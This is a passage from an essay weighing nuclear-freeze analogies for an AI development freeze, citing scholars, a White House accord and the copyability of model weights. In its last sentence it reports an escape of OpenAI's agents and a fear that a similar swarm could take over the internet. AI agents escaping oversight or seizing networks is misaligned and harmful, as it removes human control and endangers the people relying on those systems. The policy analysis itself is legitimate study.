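Several scholars think nuclear comparisons do more harm than good. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that a president decides whether to launch American nuclear weapons, while the heads of a few companies decide whether to release an AI model. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving individuals so much power. Because of this difference, an AI freeze would require Washington to restrict the companies that own the technology, whereas in 1982 it could have stopped buying missiles.

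So far Washington has mostly left that job to the companies. After technology executives met Trump at the White House on 29 September, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Amodei described the resulting accord more favorably because it encouraged other companies to accept embedded evaluators. Under either description, the accord was not a commitment China could rely on.

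AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can copy them. Governments can count and dismantle warheads, but no treaty can recall every copy of a model once a company has published its weights. Even under a freeze, anyone could therefore build on the best published model. This helps followers, which weakens the charge that a freeze would lock them in place, but it also makes the freeze less effective.

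An AI freeze would do more commercial harm than a nuclear freeze would have done. Stopping the MX and the B-1 would have saved the government money, and few voters would have missed them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear model is conceptually flawed because AI, as a general-purpose technology, is fundamentally different. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and would hurt industry and financial markets. The objection is strong against a ban on using AI and weaker against a freeze that leaves existing models in service, though companies and investors would still oppose losing future models.

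*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. That warning counts against both freeze campaigners who treat any new model as a catastrophe and opponents who treat a lead of a few months as the difference between safety and defeat.

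The largest difference is that the danger from AI may come from the systems themselves. Each country's nuclear missiles threatened the other, so each government valued a freeze mainly for the limits it would put on the other. Scher and colleagues believe that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction whoever built it. If they are right, a lead in building it gives no advantage, and a country loses nothing by letting its rival keep one. But governments would have to believe this before such a disaster happened, whereas supporters of the nuclear freeze could point to Hiroshima as evidence of the danger. The escape of OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, as Amodei admits, though he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.
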